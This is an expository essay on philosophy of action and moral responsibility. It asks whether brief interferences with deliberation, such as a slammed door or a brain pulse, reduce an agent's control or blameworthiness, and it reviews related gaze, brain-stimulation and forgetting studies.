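# Whether small causal interferences with an agent's reasoning undermine its control and responsibility

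## What a small interference is and what it might undermine

Many of the best-known cases in the philosophy of action and the theory of moral responsibility involve drastic intrusions into a person's mind, such as brain surgery, brainwashing or an overpowering addiction. Ordinary deliberation, in which a person calls considerations to mind, weighs them and settles what to do, is subject to far smaller disturbances. A noise, a piece of bad news or perhaps a chance event in the brain can shift her attention from one consideration to another, and her decision may change as a result. Philosophers disagree about whether disturbances of this size reduce her agency (her capacity to act intentionally, or her exercise of it on an occasion), her control over what she does, or her responsibility for it (whether she is open to praise or blame).

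### A manager and a slammed door

A hospital pharmacy manager discovers that a colleague made a dangerous dosing error, and she is deciding whether to report him. She is thinking about the patients he could harm if he makes the error again, and she is leaning towards reporting him. Then a door slams. When she returns to the decision, she thinks about how awkward a report would be: the interview, the colleague's face, the months of working beside him afterwards. She reasons from these concerns and decides to stay silent. Without the slam, she would have kept thinking about the patients and reported him.

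The story has four versions. In each, her attention shifts in the same way at the same moment, and the rest of her deliberation is the same.

- A draught slams the door, and nobody meant anything by it.
- No door slams. A random fluctuation in her brain shifts her attention.
- Another colleague, who wants the error to stay hidden, slams the door on purpose to break her train of thought.
- Someone with the same wish has set up a device that acts on her brain directly. She hears nothing.

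Comparing the versions in pairs helps isolate what might matter. The draught and the deliberate slam sound alike to the manager, so any difference between them must come from another person's intention. The deliberate slam and the device both carry out somebody's plan, but only the slam affects her through her hearing. In the fluctuation case, the shift has no outside cause and, if the fluctuation is truly random, no cause that made it inevitable.

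Philosophers have used the same method on much larger changes. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) presents a pair of examples. In the first, which comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, psychologists erase the values of Sweet Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth, while she sleeps, and implant those of a man who enjoys killing. She wakes with a desire to kill a neighbour, finds to her surprise that it fits her values, makes a plan and carries it out. In the second, a freak electromagnetic storm over Natalie's house causes much the same change in her overnight. Natalie has no manipulator, so anger at a manipulator cannot be why someone excuses both women. The manager's case allows a similar test. Someone who excuses her when the device fires but blames her when the draught blows needs to explain what difference the device makes,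 since a draught could have caused the same shift of attention.

### What makes an interference small

A small interference is a brief, local cause that affects an agent's deliberation but is not a reason she considers and does not remove her capacity to deliberate. "Small" describes how much the cause changes in the agent. The slam changes which consideration the manager is thinking about, but not her beliefs about the error, her concern for patients or her ability to weigh the two. The consequences may still be enormous, since a patient may die if she stays silent.

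The interference also lasts only a second or two, and afterwards nothing prevents the manager from going back to the thought she lost. She might do so that evening and write the report then.

The ordinary cases are also nonsystematic, meaning that they occur irregularly and with no constant direction. Today's slam favoured silence, but another next week might interrupt her worries about awkwardness and favour a report. Suppose instead that a device fired every time she thought of reporting anybody. Each pulse would be as brief as before, but together they would repeatedly push her decisions the same way, and the result would look more like a change of character. Unlike the draught, the deliberate slam and the single pulse in the four versions above are aimed at a particular outcome, but they are not systematic in this sense because they do not recur.

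Whether a cause works through reasons depends on how the agent interprets it. If the manager takes the slam as a sign that someone is angry and will retaliate if she speaks up, she weighs that threat along with her other reasons, and the noise no longer fits the definition of a small interference. Bad news may or may not work through reasons. News that the hospital faces a lawsuit over dosing errors bears on whether to report, but news that her boiler has broken does not, though it may sour her mood and so change what she dwells on.

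Coercion differs from all this because it works through reasons, and overwhelming ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* recounts that Moritz Schlick, writing in 1930, called a person unfree when chains or locked doors hinder him, or when someone forces him at gunpoint to do what he otherwise would not do. The manager also does what she otherwise would not have done, but nobody forces her and nothing blocks the report, so on Schlick's account she remains free. The fact that she would have decided differently without the slam is not enough to make it a form of compulsion.

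An agent is compelled from within when he acts on a desire he cannot resist. Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it as hard as he can, but takes the drug anyway. Real addiction seldom fits this picture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, since people with addictions hold off when a police officer is standing next to them and will often forgo a drug for a modest payment. The unwilling addict is still useful as a limiting case because the manager is so unlike him. Her wish to avoid a scene is of ordinary strength, and it influenced her because she happened to be thinking about it.

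Sally's case differs because the psychologists leave her no part of her old outlook from which to object to the killing. Mele makes a related complaint about another of his characters, Beth, to whom neuroscientists give the values of a woman named Ann. He calls Beth's self-government "ersatz" because others imposed the values by which she governs herself. The slam imposes no values on the manager. She still cares about patients, and by the next morning she may well be ashamed of her silence because it fell short of standards she held all along.

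### Intention, control and blame

Someone who asks whether the silence was "really" the manager's may be asking several things at once: whether she stayed silent intentionally, whether she had control over staying silent, and whether she is fully or partly blameworthy for it.

The usual view is that the manager keeps quiet intentionally. On the standard causal theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, an action is intentional when the right mental states cause it in the right way. The right states are those that make the action reasonable from the agent's own point of view. The manager wants to avoid a painful scene, believes that silence will avoid it, and decides on silence for that reason. Her decision itself can be the action in question, since Caruso and Pereboom, in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, count decisions as actions along with bodily movements.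 An action can also be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Someone who turns on a light and alerts a burglar they didn't know was there turns on the light intentionally but alerts the burglar unintentionally. Similarly, the manager keeps quiet intentionally, though she does not aim to expose the next patient to danger.

Not everyone would say yes about the device. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that when other people intervene in a brain process to guarantee what someone decides, making that decision is no longer the person's intentional action, even if a machine carries out the intervention. He sees no such problem with a reliable brain prosthesis that replaces damaged tissue and helps its owner decide. His argument concerns interventions that guarantee an outcome, and whether it applies to a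 device that only shifts attention depends on how much of the decision the device leaves to the manager.

Establishing that an agent acted intentionally does not settle whether it was in control or responsible. Mele has pointed out that the standard theory is a theory of intentional action, and that its defenders never offered it as an account of self-controlled, autonomous or free action. Examples support this distinction. A clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint opens it intentionally. Sally stalks her neighbour with care and forethought, yet many people would excuse her. A three-year-old can hide his brother's shoe on purpose, but very young children are not generally considered morally responsible.

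A person can also control an action without being to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, causing her to fall and break her arm. If John mistook the button for a light switch, and the mistake was not his fault, he is not to blame, even if he was free not to press it.

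Blame also comes in degrees. De Marco and Cyr report one response to manipulation cases, on which the victim is blameworthy, but less so than other people, because the manipulation made it harder for him to do the right thing. The slam might slightly reduce the manager's blame in the same way, but only if it made reporting harder for her, and a lost train of thought is usually easy to recover.

Showing that something besides the manager caused the silence doesn't help much either. Caruso and Pereboom distinguish causal responsibility from moral responsibility. A fallen branch can be causally but not morally responsible for a damaged roof. The door is causally responsible for the silence in the same way, but so are the colleague's error and the manager's coming to work that day, and nobody thinks these excuse her.

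A person can be responsible for her conduct in several senses. An action is attributable to her when it reflects who she is. She is answerable for it when others can fairly ask for her reasons, and accountable for it when resentment, blame or punishment would be appropriate. The slam probably undermines attributability most, since a silence that depended on a draught is poor evidence of what the manager is like. It has little effect on answerability, because she could still truthfully explain that she said nothing because she dreaded the scene, and her questioner could reply that this was a bad reason. The discussion from here on concerns accountability, which is the disputed sense.

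### Control, knowledge and desert

Most theorists hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she meets two conditions. One is the control condition, which requires her to have the right kind of power over what she does. Philosophers disagree about what that power is. Some identify it with the ability to do otherwise, some with acting as one chooses without outside constraint, and some with reasons-responsiveness. A process or agent is reasons-responsive when it would recognise and act on different reasons if they were present.

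The epistemic condition, or knowledge condition, concerns what the agent is aware of. It plausibly requires her to know what she is doing, what makes it morally significant, what may result from it and what else she could do, though philosophers dispute the last requirement. A minute before the slam, the manager met all four. Afterwards she still believes that patients are in danger, but she is not thinking about it. Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman, require the belief to be conscious at the time of action, and on their view the slam may have given her an excuse. Others think a dormant belief is enough. They point to a babysitter who forgets about an infant's allergy and feeds the child the wrong food, yet seems blameworthy. They add that on the stricter view people could escape blame by deliberately avoiding thinking about what they were doing. That objection has less force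 in the manager's case, because the slam distracted her and she did not try to avoid the thought.

So the same shift of attention might threaten responsibility by weakening her control or by making her unaware of something. Philosophers usually treat control and awareness as separate conditions for responsibility, but some treat awareness as one component of control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*.

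These conditions are usually meant to secure responsibility in the sense of basic desert. *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism*, a commentary on Derk Pereboom's work, gives his definition. A person who is responsible in this sense for a wrong action deserves blame just because she performed it, understanding that it was wrong, and not because of the good effects of blaming her or any rule that people might have agreed on. McKenna (2019) observes in *Basically Deserved Blame and Its Value* that many philosophers define free will as the control that such desert requires.

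The choice of this sense matters for the manager. Schlick thought the whole point of blame was to give people motives for the future. On his view, her employer could blame her to make her more careful the next time she loses her thread, and what slammed the door would hardly matter. It is harder to say whether she deserves the blame, and the cause of the shift might matter to that question.

### Determinism

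Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together leave only one possible future. Compatibilists hold that people could be morally responsible even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists deny it. Peter van Inwagen's version of the Consequence Argument, a well-known argument for incompatibilism, starts from the premise that neither the remote past nor the laws of nature are up to us. Van Inwagen argues that if our actions follow from these, our actions are not up to us either. Compatibilists have traditionally replied that a person whose choice has causes still makes the choice, and that the causes take away her freedom only when they work against her will, as chains do.

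Incompatibilists draw different conclusions. Libertarians think that people sometimes act freely and that determinism is therefore false. Caruso and Pereboom think that nobody is ever responsible in the basic-desert sense.

The slammed door raises a separate problem from determinism, which, if true, applies to the manager's deliberation with or without the slam. An incompatibilist who accepts determinism will excuse her in both cases, as will a sceptic like Pereboom. Small interferences are a puzzle mainly for people who believe the manager would have been responsible without the slam, a group that includes both compatibilists and libertarians. Libertarians cannot dismiss the puzzle by pointing to chance, because in one of the four versions chance itself turns the manager's attention away from the patients.

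### The difficulty

If a small interference removes responsibility whenever the decision would have gone the other way without it, then almost nobody is ever responsible for a close decision. People make choices in noisy offices, or when they are tired, hungry or just off the phone, and few of them could tell which thoughts these conditions had brought to mind or driven out. Thomas Nagel raised a similar worry about luck. He wrote that once one counts everything beyond an agent's control that helps to produce her actions, "the area of genuine agency" may shrink to nothing. Nagel did not fully accept the sceptical conclusion. Neil Levy does, but it is a great deal to accept in order to excuse one manager.

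If, on the other hand, no small interference ever removes responsibility, then the manager is just as blameworthy when someone aims a device at her brain as when the wind catches the door. Many people will find that hard to accept. In Pereboom's best-known example, neuroscientists press a button that makes a man reason more selfishly, and he decides to kill. The example is persuasive because people are similarly reluctant to accept that the interference leaves his responsibility intact.

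A middle position has to distinguish tampering from noise, and the obvious ways of doing so have problems. One is to appeal to another person's intention, but nobody intended Natalie's storm, so anyone who excuses her needs a further explanation. A direct effect on the brain is not enough by itself, because the random fluctuation also affects the manager's brain without passing through her senses. If that fluctuation excuses her, similar ones presumably excuse a great many other people every day. It may be that every interference lowers blame a little and tampering lowers it more, but this does not explain why tampering should lower it more when the shift in the manager's attention is the same.

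## How a shift of attention or a pulse to the brain changes a choice

The story of the pharmacy manager assumes that a lost train of thought can reverse a decision. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tested versions of this assumption by recording where people look while they choose, picking the moment they must answer, and stimulating their brains. Most of the choices were trivial, such as which of two snacks to eat or which hand to move, but a few concerned moral questions or money. The results give a rough idea of how strong such influences are and which decisions they can change.

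### The attentional drift-diffusion model

*Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* (Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, 2010) presents a mathematical model of how attention affects a choice between two things, now called the attentional drift-diffusion model. It extends earlier models in which a person takes in noisy evidence about two options, moment by moment, and chooses one once the evidence favors it strongly enough over the other.

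The relative decision value is a single number that shows which option is ahead. It starts at 0. Evidence for the left option raises it, and evidence for the right option lowers it. She chooses the left option if it reaches +1 and the right option if it reaches −1.

In the older models this balance drifts at a steady average rate, which depends on how much better one option is than the other. Krajbich and colleagues made the rate depend on where the person is looking as well. In each millisecond the balance changes by:

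- d(r_left − θ·r_right) + noise, while she looks at the left option
- d(θ·r_left − r_right) + noise, while she looks at the right option

Here r_left and r_right are the values she places on the two options, and d sets the overall speed. The noise is a random amount, different every millisecond, that averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. The important term is θ, a number between 0 and 1 that discounts whichever option she is not looking at. If θ were 1, looking would make no difference. If θ were 0, an option would count for nothing whenever she looked away from it. (The paper prints the second formula with the opposite sign, which would send the balance towards the wrong barrier.)

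The model also assumes that the first look goes left or right with a fixed probability, whatever the options are worth, and that looks then alternate until the balance reaches a barrier. Chance therefore enters the model through the noise and through the order and length of the looks.

To fit the model, the researchers recruited 39 Caltech students and asked them not to eat for three hours. The students rated 70 snack foods from −10 to 10, then made 100 choices between pairs of snacks they had not rated negatively, while a camera tracked their eyes. Afterwards, each student ate the snack they had chosen in one randomly selected trial. The researchers fitted the model to half the trials and checked its predictions on the other half. The best fit had d = 0.0002 per millisecond, θ = 0.3 and σ = 0.02. A θ of 0.3 means that an option counted for only 30% of its value while the student was looking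 at the other one. When the researchers fitted θ for each student separately, it averaged 0.52 and was below 1 for 35 of the 39.

### A worked example

Suppose a student has rated both snacks 5 and looks first at the left one, for 300 milliseconds. The balance moves up by an average of 0.0002 × (5 − 0.3 × 5), or 0.0007, each millisecond. After 300 milliseconds it has moved by 0.21, about a fifth of the way to the left barrier. The noise over the same period has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √300, or about 0.35, so it will often be larger than the effect of the look.

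A lead of 0.21 gives the left snack about a 60% chance of winning if the later looks favour neither snack, so that the balance has no average drift from then on. A balance that wanders without drift between two barriers reaches the upper one with a probability equal to its distance from the lower barrier divided by the distance between the two, which here is 1.21 / 2. If the first look had gone to the right snack, the left one would have won about 40% of the time.

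This is an approximation that ignores the few choices that end during the first look and treats later looks as cancelling out at every moment. Real looks alternate, so the second look goes to the right snack and reduces the left snack's lead. If the student alternated strictly, looking at each snack for 300 milliseconds at a time, the left snack's chance would fall to about 55%.

Now suppose the left snack is worth 10 and the right one 2. While the student looks at the better snack, the balance moves towards it by 0.0002 × (10 − 0.3 × 2), or 0.00188 per millisecond. While she looks at the worse snack, the balance still moves towards the better one, but by only 0.0002 × (0.3 × 10 − 2), or 0.0002 per millisecond. The balance tends to move towards the better snack wherever she looks, and her attention changes only how fast it moves. With the same assumption about later looks, the better snack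 wins more than 99% of the time if she looks at it first and about 98% of the time if she looks at the other first.

The second example goes beyond the data, because the researchers analysed only pairs whose ratings differed by 5 or less. For a pair within that range, such as 7 and 4, people choose the higher-rated snack about 93% of the time if they look at it first and about 79% if they don't. The first look therefore shifts the probability of choosing a snack by about 20 percentage points when the ratings are equal, 14 when they differ moderately and about 2 when they are far apart.

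Attention has the reverse effect on things people dislike. A negative value counts against an option, and it counts more while the person is looking at that option. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* notes that in earlier experiments, people were more likely to choose items they looked at longer, unless the items were aversive, in which case they chose them less often. If attention affects thoughts as it affects choices between snacks, dwelling on an awkward scene would make a person more anxious to avoid it.

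### Whether looking influences choosing

The students chose the snack they had rated higher only 78% of the time. They tended to choose the snack they had looked at last or looked at longer, even after the researchers corrected for the ratings. This alone does not show that looking affected the choice, since people may look longer at what they already prefer.

Several findings count against that explanation. The students were no more likely to look first at the better snack than at the worse one. Their looks between the first and the last did not last longer when the snack was more highly rated. Krajbich and colleagues also simulated a rival model in which a growing preference lengthened looks but looks had no effect on preference. This model could reproduce the link between looking time and choice only by generating more looks than the students had made. Even so, the researchers warned that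 their data alone could not establish causation.

*Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026) examines attention that comes after a person has decided. A last look of that kind would match the choice without having influenced it, so the correlation between last looks and choices may overstate how much looking influences choice.

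Experiments that control attention from outside offer a better test. Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, manipulated people's attention during perceptual judgments, which biased the judgments as the model predicts. Krajbich and colleagues cite earlier experiments that biased choices by controlling how long people looked at each option. So looking probably has some influence of its own, at least on simple choices.

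Some of that influence is systematic. The students looked left first on 74% of trials, and those who did so more often tended to choose the left snack more often, with a correlation of 0.38. Krajbich and colleagues suggest that reading habits may help explain why shelf space at the top left is more valuable to sellers. A habit like this pushes a person's decisions the same way day after day, whereas chance variation in how long a look lasts has no constant direction, so it is more like the slammed door.

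### Timing a moral decision by the eyes

A student choosing between crisps and a chocolate bar has little reason to care if a glance changes the choice. In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015) looked for a similar effect in answers to moral questions. Participants heard statements over headphones, such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable", then saw two possible answers on a screen, here "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". They looked back and forth between the answers until the screen went blank and they were prompted to choose.

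The researchers controlled only the timing of the prompt. They did not change what participants saw or try to direct their eyes. Before each trial, a computer secretly picked one answer at random as the target. It issued the prompt once the participant had looked at the target for a total of at least 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for at least 250, or after three seconds if that had not happened.

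The 20 people in the main version chose the target on 58.2% of the trials in which their gaze triggered the prompt. In a repeat, another 21 people could also answer before the prompt if they had made up their minds. When they waited for it, they chose the target 55.4% of the time. In both groups, the answer a person was looking at when the prompt arrived predicted her choice better than the difference in how long she had looked at each answer.

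No participant noticed the connection between their gaze and the prompt's timing, even when the researchers asked afterwards whether the timing had seemed odd. Participants didn't treat the questions as trivial either. In the repeat, they rated the issues' importance at 4.9 out of 7 on average, and the ratings were about the same whether or not they had chosen the target.

These percentages leave out the trials on which time ran out, which can make the timing seem to have an effect when it has none. Imagine 100 trials on which the timing makes no difference. The participant prefers the target on 50 of them and the other answer on 50. On 16 of the trials where she prefers the other answer, she barely glances at the target, so time runs out. If the researchers discard those 16, she chooses the target on 50 of the remaining 84, or about 60%. In the main version of the real experiment, time ran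 out on 15.8% of trials.

Counting every trial fixes this, because the computer picked the targets at random. When Pärnamets and colleagues counted them all, the figures fell to 53.8% in the main version and 53.3% in the repeat. Both were still statistically significant, but they represent only three or four extra choices of the target per hundred trials.

In an adjusted replication in 2018, Newell and Le Pelley found an effect on some perceptual judgments but none on moral ones once they included trials that timed out. They concluded that the original result came from excluding those trials and that such a subtle manipulation does not affect moral reasoning. Falandays and Spivey (2020), in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, describe this work and offer another explanation for the missing moral effect. Newell and Le Pelley had reused the original questions in a culturally different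 population, whose members may have had firmer opinions about them.

Falandays and Spivey therefore wrote new versions of the questions and kept 36 on which a separate group of students had split roughly evenly. They then tested 56 students. With time-outs excluded, the students chose the target 62.7% of the time. On time-outs they chose it only 20.2% of the time, the pattern the critics had described. Across all trials, they chose it 52.3% of the time. This was significantly above chance in a simple test, but not in a stricter analysis that allowed for differences between students and between questions (p = 0.087). Again, no participant reported noticing the manipulation.

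The studies suggest that the timing of a prompt may change a few moral answers in a hundred, though even that is uncertain. Their design may also exaggerate the effect of an ordinary interruption, because participants had to answer at once and could not reconsider. Some everyday situations come close to this. *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface* gives the hypothetical example of a woman who has given up veal on moral grounds but still loves it. In a restaurant, she looks back and forth between the veal and the chicken on the menu, and the waiter happens to ask for her order while she is looking at the veal. She orders it, though a second or two later she might have chosen the chicken.

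### Magnetic pulses and the choice of a hand

Unlike the gaze experiments, experiments with transcranial magnetic stimulation act directly on the brain. A researcher holds a coil against a person's head and sends a brief magnetic pulse that stimulates the brain tissue underneath. Brasil-Neto, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (1992), in *Focal transcranial magnetic stimulation and response bias in a forced-choice task*, used such pulses while people decided whether to lift their left or right index finger. The click of the coil was the signal to move, and participants were to choose only after hearing it.

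Pulses over the motor area, which controls movement, made people more likely to move the hand opposite the pulse. The bias appeared mainly in responses within 200 milliseconds of the click, and slower responses showed none. Pulses over the front of the brain had no more effect than pulses away from the head. Brasil-Neto and colleagues report that participants heard every click but were unaware of any bias in their choices. The researchers concluded that an outside influence can affect how the brain prepares a movement without disturbing the person's sense of having willed it.

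This result failed to replicate, so philosophers should be careful about building on it. In *The effect of transcranial magnetic stimulation on movement selection*, Sohn, Kaelin-Lang and Hallett (2003) pointed out that the original team had moved a single coil into position before each pulse, so participants knew which side would be stimulated and may have been reacting to that. They also noted that only 7% of the trials with motor-area pulses had responses under 200 milliseconds. Mark Hallett had also co-written the 1992 study.

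Sohn and colleagues placed a coil over each side of the head and fired them in random order. Six volunteers moved the hand opposite the pulse on 45% of motor-area trials and on 47% of trials in which the coil fired into the air. Among responses under 200 milliseconds, the proportion was about 45% in both conditions. Stronger pulses had no greater effect in a further experiment. The team also failed to reproduce Ammon and Gandevia's 1990 finding that hand choice seemed to depend on the direction of the current in the coil. With so few volunteers, the study could have missed a slight bias, but it should have detected a strong one.

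Stimulating a different part of the brain has produced a more promising, though still disputed, result. Oliveira, Diedrichsen and colleagues (2010), in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of posterior parietal cortex affects decisions of hand choice*, stimulated an area towards the back of the brain that helps to plan reaching movements. Participants reached for targets with whichever hand they liked. A single pulse to this area on the left side made them use their left hand more often, but a pulse on the right side made no difference.

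The reaching task lets researchers measure how close each choice is. People mostly use the right hand for targets on the right and the left hand for targets on the left, and each person has a point in between where they are equally likely to use either. Fitzpatrick, Dundon and Valyear (2022), in *Hand choice is unaffected by high frequency continuous theta burst transcranial magnetic stimulation*, recount that participants in the 2010 experiment took longer to start moving when targets were near this point, but only when they had to choose a hand themselves. This suggests that plans for the two hands were competing. The pulse, which came a tenth of a second after the target appeared, also changed hand choice most for these targets.

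Later studies of the wider effect had mixed results. Hirayama, Koga and colleagues (2021), in *Transcranial direct current stimulation of the posterior parietal cortex biases human hand choice*, passed a weak electric current through the same region on both sides of the head for ten minutes. Their 16 participants used the left hand more often after the current ran in one direction but showed no significant change when it ran in the other. Fitzpatrick and colleagues announced their predictions in advance, delivered 600 magnetic pulses in 40 seconds and then tested people's hand choices. They found no effect in 20 participants, whichever side they stimulated. Their pulses were meant to dampen the region for some time afterwards, whereas Oliveira and colleagues disturbed it while participants planned a particular reach, so the null result does not directly contradict the earlier one.

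Even if the positive results hold up, they concern picking a hand, which involves very little reasoning. Participants in the 1992 task usually had no reason to prefer either finger, and a response within 200 milliseconds leaves almost no time to consider reasons. Picking a hand resembles deliberating over whether to report a colleague only in that the person selects one of two actions.

### Brain stimulation and unfair offers

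In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, both receive what the proposer suggested, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. When an offer is unfair, she has a real reason to accept it, because refusing costs her money, and a real reason to refuse it, because refusing punishes the proposer. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes of Fairness-Related Decision Making* reports that responders refuse nearly half of offers below 20% of the total.

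In 2006 Knoch and colleagues used repeated magnetic pulses to disrupt the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead involved in controlling behaviour. Responders accepted more unfair offers, yet still judged them unfair. The stimulation seems to have reduced the effect of unfairness on their choices without changing their ability to recognise it.

A later experiment found a similar effect using electric current. *Functions of the right DLPFC and right TPJ in proposers and responders* reports that responders accepted an average of 5.74 offers when the current was meant to suppress the region, compared with 4.15 under sham stimulation. Their judgments of fairness again stayed the same. The amounts proposers kept for themselves also stayed the same, which suggests that stimulation did not make people greedier in general.

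In *Causal Role of the Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex in Organizational Fairness Perception*, however, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2020) applied the same kind of suppressing current during a modified version of the game, and participants refused offers more often. *Empathy Moderates the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* reports that the effect of magnetic stimulation varies with a person's empathy. The direction of the effect may therefore depend on the task and on who is playing.

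Stimulation of this kind is also a poor example of a small interference. It can change how a brain region works across a series of decisions, whereas a slammed door interrupts one train of thought. Participants who repeatedly accept unfair offers because of the stimulation are under a systematic influence for as long as its effect lasts. These experiments make it plausible that a device could alter how a person acts on her reasons, but they do not show that a single pulse could.

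### Near-ties

The snack and reaching experiments provide the best evidence that small influences matter most in close decisions. In both, the researchers could estimate how evenly matched the options were for each participant. The snack model fits choices in which looking at a snack has less effect as the gap in value between the options grows. In the reaching experiment, pulses to the parietal cortex had their largest effect where a person was about equally likely to use either hand.

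The moral experiments add less than they may appear to. Falandays and Spivey found their small effect on moral questions that had divided a group of students almost evenly, while on non-moral questions participants chose the target 49% of the time. But a group can divide evenly even if everyone in it has a firm opinion, and participants rated their confidence in their moral answers at 5.6 out of 7, slightly higher than for the non-moral questions. The non-moral questions had simple yes-or-no answers that people could read at a glance, and time ran out on 65% of those trials, so the manipulation seldom had a chance to work.

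In Falandays and Spivey's computer simulation of the gaze task, the target won 57.8% of the time when the two answers had equal value, and still won 55.5% of the time when one was worth four times as much as the other. So in their model, this kind of influence is not limited to exact ties. The ultimatum game studies don't settle whether there is such a limit, because a refusal rate of about half across many people does not show that any one responder was torn between accepting and refusing.

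The evidence suggests that a brief shift of attention is more likely to change a decision the closer the agent rates the options, and that it will rarely do so when one option is far ahead. Whether a given disturbance changes someone's choice therefore depends partly on what she values. In the snack model, a look that often decides between two foods rated 5 has little effect on someone who rates them 10 and 2. If moral decisions work in a similar way, a person who cared much more about one side would usually have made the same choice despite the disturbance.

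Options are close in this sense when they have similar felt value, meaning that they attract or repel the person about equally as she decides. The students' ratings measured how much they wanted to eat a snack, and the model does not measure how much an option ought to count, which can differ from its felt value. The woman in the restaurant may be almost evenly torn between the veal and the chicken even though she believes that eating veal is wrong. Similarly, reporting a colleague and staying silent may feel about equally hard to someone who dreads a scene, even when the danger to patients plainly matters more than her discomfort.

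## Responsibility for what does and does not come to mind

People do not choose most of the thoughts that occur to them while they decide. If the manager is fully to blame for her silence, she must somehow be answerable for losing her train of thought, or at least for not recovering it. Philosophers have approached this problem mainly through cases in which someone forgets to do something he fully intended to do.

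### Randy and the bourbon

*Vigilance and Control* (Murray and Vargas 2020) describes a man named Randy who is about to leave home for the office when Al calls to say that they are out of bourbon. Randy's usual route passes a liquor store, so he promises to buy some. On the way he starts thinking about a paper he is writing on omissions, and he is still thinking about it when he reaches his department and realises that he has forgotten the bourbon.

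Al will blame Randy, and Randy probably owes him an apology. Yet it is hard to identify anything in Randy's mind that he could be blamed for. He never decided to break his promise, did not want to let Al down, and did not believe he was doing so. He still intended to buy the bourbon as he passed the shop, but he wasn't thinking about it. So he made no bad choice and had no bad motive, and some theories require one or the other for blame.

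In seven experiments with 6,181 participants, Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026, *Forgetting and blame*) found that people who attributed a failure to forgetting usually received more blame than they otherwise would have. Participants tended to think that such failures could and should have been prevented, and this judgment statistically accounted for the extra blame. Forgetting reduced blame when the person had made an effort to remember or had a cognitive impairment. The experiments measured how people blame, which may differ from how they ought to, but the results suggest that ordinary blame for lapses depends heavily on whether the person could have avoided them.

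Unlike Randy, the manager makes a decision, and for a reason she could state. Her case is closer to one in Clarke's *I Didn't Think of That* (2023), in which a doctor chooses between two medications. The doctor's choice is reasonable given everything that occurs to her, but it has slipped her mind that the patient has a condition that makes the other drug far better. The manager likewise knows what she is choosing, but the best reason against it no longer comes to mind. She can be blamed directly, to some extent, for her decision, since she put her own comfort ahead of a duty to report. How much more blame she deserves depends on whether she is responsible for not thinking of the patients.

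### Priority maps

According to a leading account in cognitive science, attention depends on a priority map, which assigns a single score to each thing a person could attend to. The score represents the expected value of attending to that thing, and the person attends to whatever scores highest. Most of the research is about objects in view, but many researchers think attention to thoughts and memories follows similar principles.

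To illustrate how this might work with invented numbers, suppose the manager's map gives the danger to patients a score of 8 and the awkward scene a 7, so she thinks about the patients. The slam enters the map at 10 and takes her attention for a second. By the time its score has dropped, the patients score 7 and the scene 8, so she thinks about the scene when she returns to her decision. If her attention drifts by itself, the same two scores change places without a slam, perhaps because her dread has been building or perhaps by chance.

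The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on empirical approaches to responsibility separates two steps in this account. In the first, the brain builds the map by combining many cues into scores. The entry calls this step subpersonal, meaning that it happens inside the person but is not something she does. In the second, a rapid decision based on the scores shifts the person's attention. The entry counts this step as the person's own doing, partly because people experience themselves as turning their attention to things. Chandra Sripada's valuationist model of human agency, published in 2025, belongs to the same family of theories. These theories hold that the mind constantly estimates the value of a person's options in light of her goals, and that even conduct that feels automatic results from quick decisions based on those estimates.

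If only the second step is the person's doing, Randy has an odd defence. The mistake occurred in the first step, which on this view he does not perform, when the scores failed to change as he neared the shop. He carried out the second step correctly, because continuing to think about omissions was the right selection given those scores.

Clarke argues against this defence by pointing out that people take credit for thinking of things, although nobody can decide to have a particular thought before having it. Someone who says "I thought of that" is reporting something she did, even if she did not do it intentionally. Clarke quotes the philosopher Gary Watson, who says of the automatic systems people rely on that "their success is our success" and that their failures are ours too. Someone who takes credit for the successes of her memory therefore has little ground for treating its failures as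 things that merely happen to her.

### Vigilance

Murray and Vargas say Randy's fault was a failure of vigilance, which they define as the capacity to become consciously aware of considerations that matter morally or practically to what one is doing. Psychologists attribute much of this capacity to a cognitive control system that detects conflicts between habit and other goals and links plans to cues in the surroundings. Randy was heading to his office out of habit, and the sight of the shop should have reminded him of his promise. He had the capacity to remember it, and because he had promised, Al could reasonably expect him to use that capacity.

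They contrast Randy with Faye, who is broke and walks past a shop where she would have won a large cash prize as the millionth customer. Like Randy, she misses something that matters to her, but she never had the information and could not have got it, so it would be unfair to say she should have been more alert.

How much vigilance people can demand of someone depends on the situation. Murray, in *Responsibility and Vigilance*, compares driving on an empty highway in Wyoming with driving on a crowded city street at rush hour. He connects the capacity for vigilance to the expected value of control, a neuroscience theory that the brain weighs the likely benefit of concentrating on something against the effort it takes. People can make important plans easier to recall by putting more effort into forming them.

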